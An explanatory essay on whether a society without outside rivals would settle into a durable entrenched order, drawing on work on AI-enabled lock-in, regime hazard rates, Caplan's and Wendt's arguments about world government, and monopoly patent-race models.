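# Would an AI-driven society settle into an entrenched order once competition is removed?

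## What would it mean for a society to settle into an entrenched order?

An entrenched order is a political or economic arrangement whose dominant party has both the means and the motive to stop anyone else from taking its place. Political scientists have long studied why some regimes last and others fall, and economists have asked much the same about firms with few rivals. A smaller literature, mostly by philosophers and AI researchers, suggests that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might let such an order last far longer than any in history, provided that nobody strong enough to challenge it remains. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time if it faced no competition from other states and had AI to help hold it in place.

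The claim applies to any state, bloc or firm that no longer faces serious rivals, not necessarily to the whole world. It often merges the idea that an entrenched order could last if somebody built one with the idea that societies tend to end up in one. A person can accept the first and reject the second, and the arguments for them are quite different.

### Equilibrium, stability and barriers

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. A game can have many equilibria, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* notes that some of them do not look like reasonable outcomes. An equilibrium also need not be stable. Milchtaich (2023), in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, gives the example of an object perched on top of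 a rock. No net force acts on it, so it is at equilibrium, but a small push sends it down. To judge stability, one also has to look at the forces (or, in a game, the incentives) at nearby points.

A political version of one of Milchtaich's small games shows the difference. Suppose every officer in an army must side with either the incumbent or a challenger. The incumbent is the ruler, party, state or firm that now holds the dominant position, and a challenger is anyone, inside or outside, who could replace it or force it to change. An officer who backs the incumbent gets a payoff equal to the share of officers who do the same. An officer who backs the challenger gets three times the share who back the challenger. If everyone backs the incumbent, each gets 1 and a lone defector gets roughly nothing, so nobody switches, even though each would get 3 if they all switched together. If a share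 *s* of the officers defects, defecting gives the higher payoff only when 3*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above one quarter. A plot by a tenth of the officers therefore fails, while a plot by a third brings down the regime.

This order is locally stable, meaning that it returns to its former state after small shocks, though a large one may still end it. If the incumbent imposes a penalty *c* on every defector, the tipping point rises to (1 + *c*)/4. At *c* = 2 a plot needs three quarters of the army, and at *c* = 3 no plot is large enough. The punishment works as a barrier to entry, an economic term for a cost or obstacle that a challenger must overcome and the incumbent need not. An entrenched equilibrium is a locally stable order in which the incumbent can and wants to keep such barriers high. Driving on the left is also locally stable, but it isn't entrenched in this sense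 because nobody has to guard it. The toy game leaves out where *c* comes from. Someone has to carry out the punishment, and until now that has been people who could also defect.

### Lock-in and path-dependence

Writers on the far future usually speak of lock-in rather than equilibrium. The most careful definition is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. Human extinction would qualify, as would an event that left every powerful actor with values from a narrow subset of those once possible and made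 it very unlikely that any of them would ever adopt values outside it.

On this definition, lock-in depends on the probabilities that a very well-informed observer would assign. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described it as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it requires saying who has the ability to make a change. For example, if a ruler builds AI systems that do not want a certain reform, it is unclear whether the reform is impossible or just something nobody in power will ever choose.

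William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows but finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests that change is impossible, whereas the cases that worry him most are ones where the people in power could change course but never do. Defining it as any state that persists would leave out a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust. He also wants to cover cases such as the United States or China becoming the sole dominant power. The winner's government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country had won would still matter in the long run. So he prefers "persistent path-dependence": effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the value of the future. He adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from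 ordinary path-dependence, because there is no set threshold for how much uncertainty counts as notable.

An entrenched regime may fall after three centuries without having locked in anything, while a brief regime can lock in a great deal if it determines which of several futures remains possible.

### Four kinds of competition

"Without competition" can mean several things. States compete with one another through war, trade and the example they set. Parties and factions compete for office within a state, firms compete for customers, and people with different ideas compete for adherents.

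Competition for political office is easier to measure than competition between ideas. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997), a study of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, counts office as contested when an opposition has some chance of winning it through elections. In doubtful cases, it counts a country as a democracy only if the incumbents had lost an election. For ideas, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" to mean that a population's confident false beliefs become entrenched through feedback loops between people and language models. This does not require a state, party or firm to defeat its rivals. In the paper's simulations, diversity falls well before the end state. The paper also finds a loss of conceptual diversity around the release of new model versions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and presents this as partial support for the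 hypothesis.

Ending one kind of competition need not end the others. The closest concept to a world without outside rivals is the "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic would qualify as well as a dictatorship, and it could contain an enormous variety of people and organisations pursuing different aims. Elections and markets could continue inside it. Conversely, the rulers of East Germany ended competition for office while still facing a rival German state next door.

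Rivalry between states can also end only in part. If technology brought about defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, conquest could stop while many states survived. MacAskill thinks this could freeze the balance of power even if no hegemon (a power, or united group of powers, that no outside rival can match) ever emerged. The states could still trade and see one another prosper or decline.

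Ending competition for power need not end competition between ideas, but it may well do so. MacAskill points out that a world dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument. The claim that one would cause the other still needs its own evidence.

### How long is long?

A regime's hazard rate is the chance that, if it is still standing, it will fall within the next year. The idea comes from the study of lifespans. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* describes the hazard as the probability that a living individual will soon die, and notes that the way this risk changes with age varies enormously between species. It usually rises with age, but in the naked mole rat it stays nearly constant.

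If a regime has a constant yearly hazard *h* of ending, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so even a small hazard can make very long survival unlikely. At 0.5% a year, the average regime lasts 200 years (1/*h*), but the chance of lasting 1,000 years is only about 0.7%. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the hazard has to be about 0.01% a year, fifty times lower. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Tarsney converts a forecast that humanity has even odds of surviving a century into a constant yearly hazard of about 0.69%. A regime with that hazard would have roughly one chance in a thousand of lasting 1,000 years.

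The hazard may not be constant. *The mortality of companies* describes a long dispute over whether it is for firms. On one view, the overall pattern of firms' lifespans roughly fits a constant hazard. On another, the hazard grows with age, as firms pile up rules and stale relationships or adapt so closely to one environment that a change in it ruins them. MacAskill suggests that for a powerful enough government, the hazard might instead fall with age. Its leaders might secure ten years in power, use them to secure the next twenty, use those to secure forty, and so reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

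If each stage succeeds with 90% probability, a regime has a 48% chance of completing seven stages, which would take 1,270 years. A regime that faced the same 10% risk in every decade would have about one chance in 38,000 of lasting even 1,000 years. If the first regime's risk of failure also halved from one stage to the next, its chance of lasting forever would be about 81%. Whether any government could double its planning horizon without lowering its success rate is an empirical question.

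Uncertainty about the hazard, the yearly chance that an order ends, affects how likely the order is to last. Suppose an observer gives 90% probability to a hazard of 0.5% a year and 10% to a hazard of 0.01%. The order's chance of lasting a millennium is the weighted average of its survival chances under the two hazards, which is nearly 10%. Almost all of that comes from the unlikely low hazard. Averaging the hazards first would wrongly give about 1%. So someone who thinks a near-permanent order is improbable should still not treat it as negligible.

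### Could last, or would come about?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are mostly arguing about feasibility. They hold that people with AGI could build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. They do not claim that anyone will build them, and they allow that perhaps almost no humans would want an institution whose goals they could never revise.

However, they offer one short argument for convergence. If a society has some fixed probability of entering a stable state each year, it should be expected to enter one eventually. At 1% a year, the chance of having entered one is 63% after a century and over 99% after five centuries. At 0.1% a year, reaching the same chances takes ten times as long, which is still very short on a scale of millions of years. To the objection that the yearly chance might fall towards zero, they reply that if several stable states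 look reachable today and later become permanently unlikely, something has already stabilised the world against them.

The reply may be right, but by calling an entrenched order "stable", it assumes that societies enter one and never leave. A model with two conditions, open and entrenched, can include exits as well as entries. Each year an open society becomes entrenched with probability *a* (the entry rate), and an entrenched one opens up with probability *b* (the exit rate). Over time the flows in the two directions balance, and the share of time spent entrenched settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*). Przeworski and Limongi use the same formula for democracies and dictatorships, and they point out that if one type of regime never ends, its share grows until every country has it.

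| Entry rate per year | Exit rate per year | Long-run share of time entrenched | Average length of one entrenched spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 100 years |
| 1% | 0.5% | 67% | 200 years |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% | 10,000 years |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% | 10,000 years |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 200 years |

With both rates at 1%, the society will almost certainly become entrenched eventually, but it is open half the time and no spell lasts long. If the exit rate is 0.01% instead, the society is entrenched 99% of the time. The difference between the two claims is clearest in the fourth row. Entrenched orders there last 10,000 years on average, so durability is feasible, but the society is no more often entrenched than open.

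The model assumes that both rates are fixed. *Markov Processes*, a draft textbook chapter on models of this type, explains that the long-run shares then depend only on those rates, not on where a system starts or any single disturbance along the way. On this view, a coup or an election matters little by itself, and AI would matter mainly by making entrenched orders easier to enter or harder to leave.

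The findings also depend on how regimes are categorised. Przeworski and Limongi found that richer dictatorships were no more likely than poorer ones to become democracies. When Epstein, Bates and colleagues, in *Democratic Transitions*, used a larger data set and added a middle category of partial democracies, they found that modernisation theory, which ties democracy to rising income, held up well. The exit rate depends on what counts as leaving. Przeworski and Limongi treat rule by a shah and then by ayatollahs as one unbroken dictatorship. The shah's order had ended, but office was no more open than before. Incumbents can face a high risk of losing power even when the society rarely leaves the entrenched condition.

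The case for convergence therefore depends on the exit rate, and past regimes provide only limited evidence about it. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, the only group with a long record and no falls was rich democracies, with 619 country-years in total. These regimes keep office open to challengers, so a durable regime is not necessarily an entrenched one. Even this record is too small to show that the exit rate is very low. If the true rate were 0.5% a year and the years were independent, there would still be a 4% to 5% chance of seeing no falls in 619 country-years. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 31,000 country-years without a fall. Counting past falls is therefore unlikely to settle the question, and an argument for a very low exit rate has to show which causes of regime failure would disappear, and why.

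## Does losing outside rivals steady a regime or let it decay?

Foreign rivals are the only cause of regime failure that a world without rivals removes by definition. Suppose a regime has a 0.5% yearly risk of falling, with 0.3 points from foreign threats and 0.2 from domestic ones. Without rivals, the risk drops to 0.2%. The regime's average life rises from 200 years to 500, and its chance of lasting a thousand years rises from under 1% to about 13.5%. That is a large gain, but the yearly risk is still far above the 0.01% at which lasting a thousand years is likely. The calculation also assumes that the domestic risk stays the same. If rulers without rivals grow lazy or lose track of what is going on, that risk could climb to 0.5%, which would cancel the gain.

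These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the two parts separately, and in practice they affect each other (a lost war can set off a coup). *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as what has typically brought down totalitarian states. Of these, only war clearly requires an outsider.

Arguments about decay also tend to confuse a regime's survival with its performance. A regime can govern badly, invent nothing and keep its people poor for centuries, and whether it falls often depends on whether an outsider is ready to overthrow it. Anyone who doubts that totalitarianism could ever be permanent, as the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller does, needs to explain why such a regime would fall, not just show that it would stagnate.

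### What rivals do to a regime

Conquest is the most obvious way for an outsider to end a regime. The international-relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought the threat of conquest affected states roughly as the threat of bankruptcy affects firms. No authority stands above states to protect them, so those that fail to copy the methods of successful states risk their survival. On this view, rivals eliminate badly run regimes and scare the rest into improving.

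Selection of this kind may be quite weak, however. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 had lost their independence. About three quarters of the 66 lost it by force, hardly any of them after 1945. Monaco and Liechtenstein have outlasted most of the empires that once surrounded them. Alexander Wendt, another theorist of international relations, argued against Waltz that the survival of very small states shows that selection against weak states can't be very strong.

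Waltz's defenders can answer that a rare punishment still deters, and that a microstate usually survives because its stronger neighbours find it useful or harmless. These replies are enough to support the claim that rivals influence policy, but not the claim that they regularly remove bad regimes. If rivals seldom remove regimes now, a world without rivals lowers a regime's risk of falling by less than a list of wartime collapses would suggest.

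Rivals can also undo a regime without fighting it, because its people or officials may lose faith in it when they see a rival society doing better. This is called the demonstration effect. Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, says the West's example played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and thinks democratisation in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire the same in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. The effect requires a rival that is visibly better off, and a dictatorship whose neighbours are poor and at war can point to them as a reason not to change.

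Outside rivals also push a regime to adopt new technologies and institutions, because they make it dangerous to fall behind. Such changes usually hurt someone with influence at home, and a ruler who feels safe has little reason to take on that fight. Pressure from rivals changes regimes more often than it unseats them, and it can even prolong a regime's life by forcing it to reform in time.

Other countries can also shelter or fund a regime's opponents. Ayatollah Khomeini spent years opposing the shah of Iran from exile in Iraq and then France before he returned to take power in 1979. Under an oppressive world government there would be nowhere to go, and Somin argues that its subjects could only vote, if they were allowed to, or rebel violently. But emigration can also help a regime, because the people who leave are often those who would have made trouble. The economist Albert Hirschman argued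 that emigration to the West weakened the opposition in East Germany for decades, and that departures and protest began to reinforce each other only in 1989, when many people left at once. A regime with no outside world keeps all of its discontented people at home, so the net effect of removing the option to leave is unclear.

### Caplan's dilemma

The best-known argument that rivals limit totalitarian rule is in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), an economist's chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. An extract he posted on the economics site Econlib (2005) begins with how briefly the main totalitarian regimes lasted. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether this short duration was inherent or accidental.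 If it was accidental, later totalitarians could learn from it.

His answer depends on the succession problem, the risk that power passes to someone who changes the regime or cannot hold it together. A totalitarian order lasts only if each generation of leaders still believes in it, or at least still wants to run it. To avoid falling dangerously behind, a totalitarian state among free ones has to let able people study foreign science, trade with foreigners and learn how rival armies and economies work. Some of those people are its future leaders, and what they see abroad may demoralise them and turn them into reformers.

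A world government can isolate itself without falling behind rivals, because it has none, and its heirs have no outside world to see. Caplan concludes that the danger comes from political movement towards world government and from any technology that helps with succession.

Both sides of this dilemma can fail. Contact with free societies demoralises people only if those societies do visibly better, and falling behind them is not always dangerous. North Korea has been falling behind South Korea for half a century and has still passed power down through three generations of one family. Caplan's own examples also have a problem. Stalin's heirs had good reason to cut back on killing whatever they thought of the West, because under Stalin high officials were often the victims. Removing the outside world would take away one motive for reform, but the leaders of a totalitarian world government would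 still have this one.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quoted his estimate from the chapter of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Because this combines several uncertain steps, someone could give a low overall figure and still think such a regime quite likely to endure once in place. For example, a 25% chance of world government, a 40% chance that it turns totalitarian and a 50% chance that it then lasts would also give 5%. Caplan also warns that fear of other catastrophes could become the reason for creating a world government.

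Somin accepts the argument about rivals but has doubts about how likely global totalitarianism is. In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he calls the presence of relatively free rival societies historically "the greatest threat to the longevity of totalitarian regimes". Rivals might overthrow such a regime, as they did in Germany, or unsettle it by example, as they did in the Soviet bloc. A global regime would face neither danger. He doesn't expect a world government to start out totalitarian, but he thinks a totalitarian movement might seize one in a crisis. He points out that most of its population would never have lived in a long-established democracy, the only kind of society where no such movement has yet taken power.

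Even so, Somin guesses that if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism over the following century or two would be "far less than 50%". He is more worried about ordinary dictatorship. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of succumbing to dictatorship, and puts the risk over a century at 37%. But 37% is the chance of avoiding dictatorship, and the risk is about 63%. The corrected number strengthens his case, though only if the yearly chance stays at 1% and no dictatorship ever gives way to democracy again.

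Somin also expects a world government to perform badly well before it turns tyrannical. National governments compete for investment and skilled workers and can copy what succeeds elsewhere, but a world government would have no other governments to compete with or copy. A federal constitution could keep the provinces competing, but Somin has only moderate hopes for this remedy because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all tended to gain power over time, often in emergencies.

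### Does competition between states speed up technology?

Researchers have tested the claim about keeping up more thoroughly than the others. In *Technological Change and the International System*, the political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad ask why many countries adopt many technologies faster in some periods than in others. They study adoption rather than invention because most countries get most of their technology from abroad.

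Their theory starts from a government that chooses a level of support, *s*, for a new technology. Established firms lose from the technology and consumers gain, and both groups reward the government for taking their side. All three also care about whether the country can stand up to other states. In equilibrium, the government picks the *s* that maximises

3*V*(*s*) + *g*_f(*s*) + *g*_c(*s*)

where *V* is the value of being able to withstand a foreign challenge, *g*_f is what the technology does for firms (it falls as *s* rises) and *g*_c is what it does for consumers (it rises). *V* counts three times because the government, firms and consumers each value it. It carries more weight when disputes with other states are likely and when capabilities are spread evenly, because a country far stronger or weaker than its adversary settles most disputes without a contest. More rivalry therefore means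 more support for technology.

Milner and Solstad don't extend their model to a world without rivals, but doing so is simple. If the chance of a foreign dispute is zero, *V* drops out and the government weighs only domestic interests, *g*_f + *g*_c. It still adopts the technology if consumers would gain a lot and firms would lose little. So the theory implies that a hegemon adopts technology more slowly, and stops completely only if the interests of those who stand to lose outweigh the interests of those who stand to gain.

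For the test, they added about 16,000 observations to an existing data set on the use of twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity. The expanded data set covers roughly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008 and contains more than 90,000 yearly changes in the per-person use of a technology. They measured the concentration of power with an index that equals 0 when all states have the same capabilities and 1 when a single state has everything. A state's capabilities are the average of its shares of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use.

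Milner and Solstad find that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in their concentration index, from 0.28 to 0.24, went with a rise in average adoption from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, an increase of about 31%. This effect was larger than those of regime type, civil war or war between states in the same analysis. When they averaged the data into one worldwide figure per year, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the pace of adoption. Past changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The link was about 20% stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

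The roughly 82,000 observations in the main regression make the result look more precise than it is. Concentration has only one value a year, so there are at most 188 separate values, and neighbouring years are much alike. Large wars could also confound the result, since they raise concentration and wreck economies at the same time, but it held when Milner and Solstad allowed for the five years after each world war. It also held when they dropped steel and energy from the index, which matters because both partly measure technology use.

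The Swedish railways show the mechanism more closely. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been refusing to fund railways for more than a quarter of a century, and private attempts had failed. Large landowners feared the political consequences of industrialisation, and some opponents said that trains would spread cholera. Sweden stayed out of the Crimean War when it broke out, but the old order in Europe was visibly breaking down, and supporters of railways began to argue that they were needed for defence. Everyone involved had known for years that trains could carry troops, but the war made this matter more. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The state soon took over the building of the main lines, and by the early 1870s it was spending almost 15% of its revenue on railways.

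These findings offer little direct evidence about a world with no rivals at all. The index ranged only from 0.22 to 0.42 in the period studied, and a world state would score 1. Extending the fitted line that far implies that technology use would shrink by almost a fifth every year, which is absurd. Milner and Solstad also found no link between concentration and the invention of the twenty technologies they studied. They do have good evidence that governments let new technology in more readily when they are worried about other states. That is a finding about performance, which affects a regime's survival mainly because other states can threaten a regime that falls behind. A regime with no rivals therefore adopts technology more slowly, but is also in less danger from being slow.

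*Military Competition and Size and Composition of Economy and Government* (Teng 2012) models the same double effect. Two states divide their resources between consumption, production and arms, and their odds of victory depend on the ratio of their military strength. In the simplest version of the formula, a state with an even chance of winning raises that chance by about 2.5 percentage points if it spends 10% more on its forces. A state with a 99% chance gains about 0.1 points. Evenly matched states therefore spend the most on their armies and on the roads, courts and schools that make an economy productive enough to pay for them. An empire much stronger than its neighbours spends less on all of these.

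Teng's example is ancient Egypt, whose enclosed valley helped to produce a single empire, while open Mesopotamia stayed divided among rival states for another six centuries. Mesopotamia produced the first writing, the earliest law codes and steady advances in metalworking. Egypt went more than 1,300 years before its first major invasion. This fits the idea that an unrivalled order can be both stagnant and long-lived, but imperfectly, because Egypt's central government broke down during that time without an invasion, and competing rulers divided the country for a while.

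### The case for decay from within

Teng uses "Hume-Kant hypothesis" for the view that military competition between states promotes innovation. Immanuel Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that separate states, even in latent war, are better than merging them all under one power that grows into a universal monarchy. He thought that laws lose force as the territory under them expands, and that a soulless despotism, after destroying the seeds of good, finally falls into anarchy.

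Kant claims that a universal monarchy deadens its subjects and that it ends in anarchy. A regime might perform badly with deadened subjects and still survive, so only the ending in anarchy bears on survival. He expected anarchy because the government of so large a state would be too far from the people it rules to make them obey. When he wrote in 1795, most orders still travelled by horse or ship. India and China now each govern more people than were alive in the whole world then, so numbers and distance evidently don't have the effect he expected, or no longer do. He also argued that differences of language and religion keep peoples from merging, and this has held up better. Empires have often broken apart along such lines without outside help.

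The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that the longer a society stays stable, the more groups it accumulates that lobby for favours or fix prices. Such groups are hard to organise because each member would benefit whether or not they helped. Most therefore take a long time to form, but once formed they rarely disband. A small group also has very little reason to limit the damage it does to the economy. If its members earn 1% of the national income, they bear only about 1% of that damage, so they gain from a favour until it costs society about a hundred times what they get. Olson thought that these groups slowed the adoption of new technology. Defeat and occupation had removed them in West Germany and Japan, which he thought helped explain why those countries grew so fast after 1945 while Britain, which had kept its groups, lagged.

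On this account, the loss of rivals does harm by removing the occasional catastrophe that breaks up entrenched lobbies. But Olson's theory is mostly about economic growth rather than regime survival. Groups that live on favours from the state generally want that state to continue, and they may defend it against any challenger. A ruler can also resist the lobbies. Olson himself pointed out that a ruler who expects to take a share of everything for a long time gains from a productive economy. Such a ruler has a reason to keep lobbies weak, and a ruler with no foreign enemies could presumably plan furthest ahead.

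In *Power and Prosperity* (2000), Olson later described how the same process could bring down a regime. He argued that Soviet managers and officials slowly learned to collude against the centre. They hid what their factories could really produce and kept more of it for themselves, until the government could no longer collect enough to sustain itself. They did this without lobbies in the ordinary sense, so banning lobbies would not have helped. However, the Soviet case doesn't isolate the effect of collusion, because the state was also paying for an arms race with a richer rival, which raised the revenue it needed.

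Robin Hanson, also an economist, has a broader version of this worry. Large systems that adapt over a long time, such as old computer programs and old firms, accumulate special fixes and internal dependencies. Every change then breaks something else, so the system becomes harder to alter. In most fields this does limited damage because younger rivals replace the old system. A world government would have no younger rival to replace it, so it would keep decaying.

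The analogy supports stagnation better than it supports collapse. Banks still run decades-old programs because nobody dares to replace them. Whether firms become more likely to fail as they age is disputed, and firms, unlike a world government, face competitors. A world government might also preserve some internal competition, for example between provinces, and use it to replace parts of itself. Hanson's argument is strongest against a government that imposes one way of doing things everywhere, because one mistake could spread to the whole system and leave no healthy part to rebuild from. A large enough shock would end such a government even if it had survived smaller ones.

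Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, studies cohesion, a group's capacity to act together. Drawing on the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun, he argues in *Historical Dynamics* (2003) that cohesion grows on frontiers where very different peoples confront one another and fades where people feel safe. A cohesive frontier people builds an empire, the frontier moves outwards, and the heartland, now far from any enemy, loses the cohesion that made the empire possible. If Turchin is right, cohesion would fade throughout a world state because it would have no frontier.

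A regime might survive losing its cohesion. In Turchin's simplest model, an empire that has lost its cohesion shrinks because of pressure from its neighbours. Without that pressure, it stops expanding but keeps its land. The model leaves out civil wars, though. Turchin argues elsewhere that in long periods of peace, the number of people who expect elite positions outgrows the number of positions, and the disappointed ones become leaders of revolt. This can happen without foreign rivals. But the regime's opponents may lose cohesion in a safe society too, and a weakly united ruling class may hold on for a long time against subjects who are even less united.

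The remaining worry is that rulers don't know what their subjects think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe calls this the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a dictator, the less willing they are to criticise him, and so the less he knows how much support he has. He can try to buy loyalty by paying supporters more than they could get elsewhere, but since anyone can pretend to be loyal, he never knows whether he has paid or repressed enough. Foreign rivals provide a rough check, because lost battles and fleeing citizens are hard to hide, but a world dictator would not have this check.

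Timur Kuran has shown how such ignorance can bring a regime down with little warning. In a 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, he assumes that each person will protest openly once a certain share of the population is already protesting. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0 protests, which makes 10% of the population, and nobody else joins. If one person's threshold then falls from 20% to 10%, that person joins, which makes 20%. The next person then joins, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Before the change, the regime looked as secure as one whose people really supported it. Since people hide their thresholds, neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how close the regime is to falling.

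Of all these arguments, Kuran's comes closest to giving a cause of collapse that would work just as well without rivals. But the secrecy that hides discontent from the ruler also hides it from the discontented, who each think that few others agree, and this can keep a hated regime in place for decades. Over the long run, secrecy could therefore either raise or lower the hazard of collapse. In 1989, moreover, so many thresholds fell largely because of an external change, when it became clear that the Soviet Union would not send troops to save its allies. A revolt that removes the incumbent also needn't open up the order, since the winners may entrench themselves.

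### Is a world state a stable end point?

Wendt takes almost the opposite view from Kant. In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), he argues that the system of separate states is itself unstable and tends towards a single state with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. One reason is that weapons become more destructive, which makes war a worse way to settle disputes and forces states to pool more of their security. The other is that people and states struggle for recognition, meaning acceptance by others as equals with standing of their own. As long as the strong may still attack the weak, some lack that recognition and go on struggling for it. Wendt describes a path from a bare system of states, through growing law and collective security, to a world state in which everybody has recognition and nobody has a reason to leave. He thought this might take one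 or two centuries.

Wendt isn't much worried about the loss of outside rivals. To the objection that a political community needs an outsider to define itself against, he replies that a world state could define itself against its own violent past. But he thinks its stability would depend on equal recognition, so an empire that conquered the world and denied its subjects recognition would not be a stable end point. Caplan fears that such an empire could last a thousand years. They disagree about whether people who badly want recognition can get it from a ruler when no outsider will help them. Historical support for Wendt's view is limited, because slavery and caste lasted for many centuries in societies where the people at the bottom wanted recognition all along.

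In a 2005 reply to Wendt, Vaughn Shannon disputed that a world state is inevitable. He argued that if leaders and peoples really make choices, they can refuse to give up sovereignty, and the struggle for recognition could just as well end in a world of states that respect one another as in a merger. Kant's and Hanson's arguments suggest a different objection, that even a world state with everyone's consent might lose its ability to govern. Wendt's theory explains why people would not want to leave such a state, but it deals much less with whether the state would keep working.

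More recently, *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that several prominent theories of international relations, including realism and liberalism, also point towards the eventual unification of humanity under a "world system of governance". This means any set of global institutions that can settle disputes and reduce the competition for security between great powers, which is a weaker requirement than Wendt's world state. Separate countries could still exist, and free ones could still set an example. But Caplan's dilemma would be much weaker. A totalitarian member that no longer had to fear attack could close its borders and fall behind in technology with little military risk. It could then keep its future leaders away from foreign influence, even with free and prosperous societies next door.

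## How do incumbents keep challengers out?

An incumbent with no foreign rivals can still lose its place to a domestic challenger, such as a new firm, an opposition movement, a general or a minister. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of how incumbents deal with such challengers. The models differ on whether the incumbent usually wins, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the challenger and the people the incumbent relies on.

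### Outbidding a challenger

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery imagine a monopolist and one potential entrant competing for the patent on a new technology. The firm that spends more on research gets it, much as in an auction. If the monopoly is worth 100 and each firm would earn 35 after the entrant got in, the patent is worth 35 to the entrant. It is worth 65 to the monopolist, whose profit would otherwise fall from 100 to 35. The monopolist therefore spends slightly more than 35, the entrant gives up, and the monopoly continues.

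The monopolist can win even if the entrant is the better inventor. It wins whenever one firm alone would earn more than two firms combined (here 100 against 70), which is usually the case because rivals undercut each other's prices. It would even be worth the monopolist spending 60 on research that the entrant could do for 35. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) note that a monopolist in this position may take out patents that it neither uses nor licenses.

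Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, lists four conditions for the result: the firm that spends most must be nearly certain to win, the patent must give complete protection, the monopolist must have no competitors to begin with, and there must be no other way into the market. The last condition is demanding. If the entrant could use either of two technologies to enter, the monopolist would have to spend more than 35 on each, or over 70 in all, to protect something worth 65, so it would do better to allow entry.

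In a *Comment* on the paper, Salant (1982) objected that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed that firms cannot sell patents. If they can, an entrant who is better at research always wins the race. But with the numbers above, the patent is worth 35 to the entrant and 65 to the monopolist, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. The monopoly can therefore still survive by buying out its challenger instead of outspending it.

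Rulers do something similar when they offer a rival a ministry. But a patent sale works because a court will enforce it, and no court has authority over a ruler, so the rival can't be sure of keeping the ministry and the ruler can't be sure that the rival will stay loyal. Most of the political models start from this large difference between firms and governments.

Big research firms tend to stay big. The economist Kiedaisch cites evidence that the top 200 research spenders in the United States in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the top 200's research spending in 2003. This fits the theory of the outbidding monopolist, but it also fits the simpler explanation that some firms are good at research and stay good at it.

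### Why a secure monopolist invents less

Kenneth Arrow had reached roughly the opposite conclusion twenty years earlier. The monopolist in his 1962 model faces no threat of entry. Suppose it earns 100 and a new technology would earn 150 for whoever controlled it. The monopolist gains only 50 from inventing it, because the new profits replace the old ones. An inventor who starts with nothing gains the full 150. Economists call this the replacement effect.

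It also applies to modest improvements. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units of a good at price *p*, and an invention cuts the cost of making a unit from 50 to 40. A monopolist's profit would rise from 625 to 900, a gain of 275. In a competitive industry the price is 50 and customers buy 50 units, so an inventor who charged every producer a licence fee of just under 10 a unit would collect almost 500. The monopolist gains less partly because it sells fewer units to keep the price high.

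Arrow's result applies to cheaper ways of making the same product and doesn't always hold for new ones. A monopolist can sell the old and new products to different customers, which a newcomer can't. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, find that this can give the monopolist a stronger incentive than a newcomer has to develop the new product when it is merely different from the old one, but not when it is better.

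Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist has a stronger incentive to spend than Arrow's because only it can lose its market to an entrant. If nobody could enter, it would have no reason to pay 35 or any other amount for protection, and it would have only the weaker incentive of Arrow's monopolist. A secure incumbent should therefore innovate slowly and spend little on barriers.

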